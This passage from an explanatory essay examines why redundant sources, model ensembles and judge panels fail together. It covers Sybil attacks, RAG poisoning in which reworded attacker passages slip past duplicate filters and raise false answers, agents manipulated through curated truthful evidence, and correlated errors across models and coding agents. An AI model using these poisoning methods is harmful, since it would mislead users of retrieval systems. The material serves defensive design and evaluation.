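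$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number of sources equals $n$ when $\rho = 0$ and 1 when $\rho = 1$. For $\rho$ between 0 and 1, it stays below $1/\rho$ however many sources there are. In the example with the shared event, the correlation between any two sources is 0.47, so the five sources count as 1.7 independent ones.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models are worth $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.77) \approx 1.2$ independent ones. (Spiro gives about 1.3, which is 1/0.77, the upper limit for any number of such models.) Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research that Spiro cites.

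The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The models, which include GPT-4o, are also old.

The effective number describes ordinary errors, so it can't replace $f$ in the voting thresholds. The threat from an attacker depends on how many sources a single break-in can reach. If one break-in reaches three of the five sources, the attacker has a majority, whatever the average correlation.

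### One attacker posing as many sources

An attacker may not need to break into any source, because one party with many identities can control a large share of a system that relies on redundancy (Douceur, 2002, *The Sybil Attack*). A trusted agency can prevent this by certifying each participant's identity. Douceur showed that without such an agency, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have equal resources. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* categorized 90 papers that mention the problem, and about half of them either recommended certification or offered no solution.

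The haulage firm acts as its own certifying agency by drawing up a fixed list of five sources. An assistant that searches the open web has no such list, and anyone can register another website.

An attacker can get around a check for near-identical pages by rewording them. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave a model ten passages in one prompt. Six came from the attacker and supported the same false answer, two supported the correct answer, and two were filler. The model gave the false answer to 4.0% of questions when the attacker's passages were copies of each other, and to 22.8% when they were worded differently.

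The copies still did harm, mostly by making the model decline to answer or give some third answer. It was right on only 16% of questions with the copies and 19% with the reworded passages. If the model had answered from each passage separately, six false answers could have outvoted two correct ones.

A filter that counted shared words caught every group of copies but none of the reworded groups. A filter that compared meanings worked better, but honest pages about the same subject also resemble each other. At one setting, it caught 98.6% of reworded groups and wrongly flagged 12.1% of honest pairs. At that rate, it would flag about five of the 45 pairs among ten honest pages on one topic. A stricter setting lowered the false alarms to 1.8% but caught 85.8% of reworded groups.

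### Honest sources with one origin

Suppose the local newspaper, the traffic-data service and the other firm's routing agent all get their bridge closure reports from the highway authority's page. An attacker who changes that page then controls four of the five votes, although the other three publishers are honest and nobody has touched their systems. The roadside camera supplies the only other vote, so the attacker's false report would win four to one.

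If the assistant counted origins instead, it would have one vote for the authority and one for the camera. It could then detect the false report but not correct it, so it would have to ask a person.

Agents that read the same material have the same problem. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an attack in which five agents read a feed of truthful evidence meant to make them believe a rumour. A majority of the five accepted the rumour in 60% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Another model, which could read both the feed and the agents' reasoning, accepted it in 58% to 70% of cases. Unlike Vaid's cheating agents, these five had not influenced each other. They drew the same unsupported conclusion from the same feed, so their majority vote was little more reliable than one agent's judgment.

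### Models that make the same mistakes

Giving the agents different models should help, but models from rival companies learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Overall agreement would show little about shared errors, since two accurate models agree on most questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

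Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than a comparison with random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who compared these two models' answers would have caught almost none of the mistakes on those questions.

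In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested how shared errors affect a majority vote by giving fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was impossible to tell which one from the votes alone.

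Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which goes too far. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average score of the 15 was only 75%. A firm that doesn't know which model is best at its own questions would gain from voting. It would gain much less than it would if the models failed independently, though, since 15 independent models with that average score would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions. Some of the shared failures also had nothing to do with training. A few of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not been given, and one contained a misprint.

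Panels of models that judge other models' work have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

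Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving the more accurate judges more weight, or using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a panel of independent judges. People disagree about many of these sentences, so a "wrong" judge sometimes sided with a minority of human readers. But human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain all of the models' overlap.

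A panel can still be useful when its effective number of independent votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

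### Separately written programs with the same bugs

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Without communicating with each other, twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

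People who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose a fifth of all inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each program fails 10% of the time, so independence predicts that both fail on 1% of inputs. In fact both fail on $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 5\%$. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes this as

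$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t),$$

where $b$ and $t$ are the two failure probabilities for a given input. The first term is the 1% and the covariance is the other 4%. Ghanem's main concern is a model that writes code and another that checks it. If the two share training data, the checker is likely to miss just the flaws that the writer tends to make.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents from several companies, which wrote programs in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entrance test. On a million inputs, two or more of them failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

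Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. Using different agents did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs by different agents, in 87 both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

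Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about 0.3 inputs on average. More than half of the single-program failures came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a group could outvote it in most of those cases. No group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting therefore contained one unusually bad program well, but it did not help when two of the three had the same bug.

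Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. The share of programs that passed every test rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with three votes and 91% with five. That was less than half the gain that independent failures would have brought, and about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a backup is most needed.

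In these tests, stronger models' failures overlapped less. This can be consistent with Kim and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding, because the two groups measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched. Strong models could both fail on fewer questions and still give the same wrong answer whenever they do. A firm that has models vote on answers needs to know both rates, because a false answer wins only if several models are wrong on the same question in the same way.

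### Finding and reducing shared failures

To count origins, the firm has to find out where each source gets its information. It can ask its suppliers, keep provenance records, and look for shared mistakes. If the newspaper and the traffic service both print the Mill Lane bridge's 18-tonne limit as 81 tonnes, one has probably copied the other, or both have copied a third source. Agreement on the correct figure wouldn't show whether they had copied. Looking for shared mistakes can catch careless copiers, but an attacker who runs several sites can avoid detection by giving each site different small errors.

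Grouping can also remove honest votes. The firm loses one if it wrongly treats two independent newspapers as a single source, but if it fails to group two sites that belong to the attacker, the attacker gets an extra vote. The second mistake is usually worse when the firm has many sources, but with only three, the firm needs every honest vote.

Sources are less likely to fail together if they provide different kinds of evidence than if they only come from different vendors. The roadside camera can break or show an old picture, but a false notice on the web can't affect what the assistant learns from the picture if the assistant reads it without the notice. Ghanem makes a similar point about software. Models from two vendors usually share some training data, so they can have the same blind spots, which a rule-based program or a mathematical proof does not inherit.

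Such checks cover only what somebody designed them to cover. The camera can show a barrier but not a new weight limit. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but if the specification is wrong, the program will be wrong too. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures to an ambiguity in the 1986 specification, which every agent had received.

When a firm does have to combine models, it can choose ones that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate this difference from ordinary chat responses, without an answer key. They measure how many patterns two models' responses share by how much space is saved when the responses are compressed together, then correct for text length and the characters used. Among 38 models, pairs that differed more on this measure gave the same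 wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the association was modest. Measuring differences in the responses' meaning did not work as a substitute. Groups of five models chosen for their diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

The firm can measure overlap directly if it has questions with known answers. It divides the number of joint failures by the number expected if the models failed independently. If two models each get 20 of 200 questions wrong, the expected number is two, so ten joint failures would give a ratio of 5. The firm should repeat the test whenever a vendor updates a model, because an update can change which mistakes the model makes, and higher accuracy doesn't guarantee less overlap.

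Good models are harder to test in this way. If two models are each wrong on 1% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question in 10,000, so the firm would need tens of thousands of checked answers to estimate the ratio. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare, as in software that lives depend on.

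A test on ordinary questions also doesn't account for an attacker, who can search for a text that deceives all the models at once. Two models might make different mistakes about bridges and still accept the same forged notice. Ghanem notes that inputs designed to fool one model often work on others of the same lineage. The firm should therefore test every model it uses on the same forged notices and count how often a majority accepts them.
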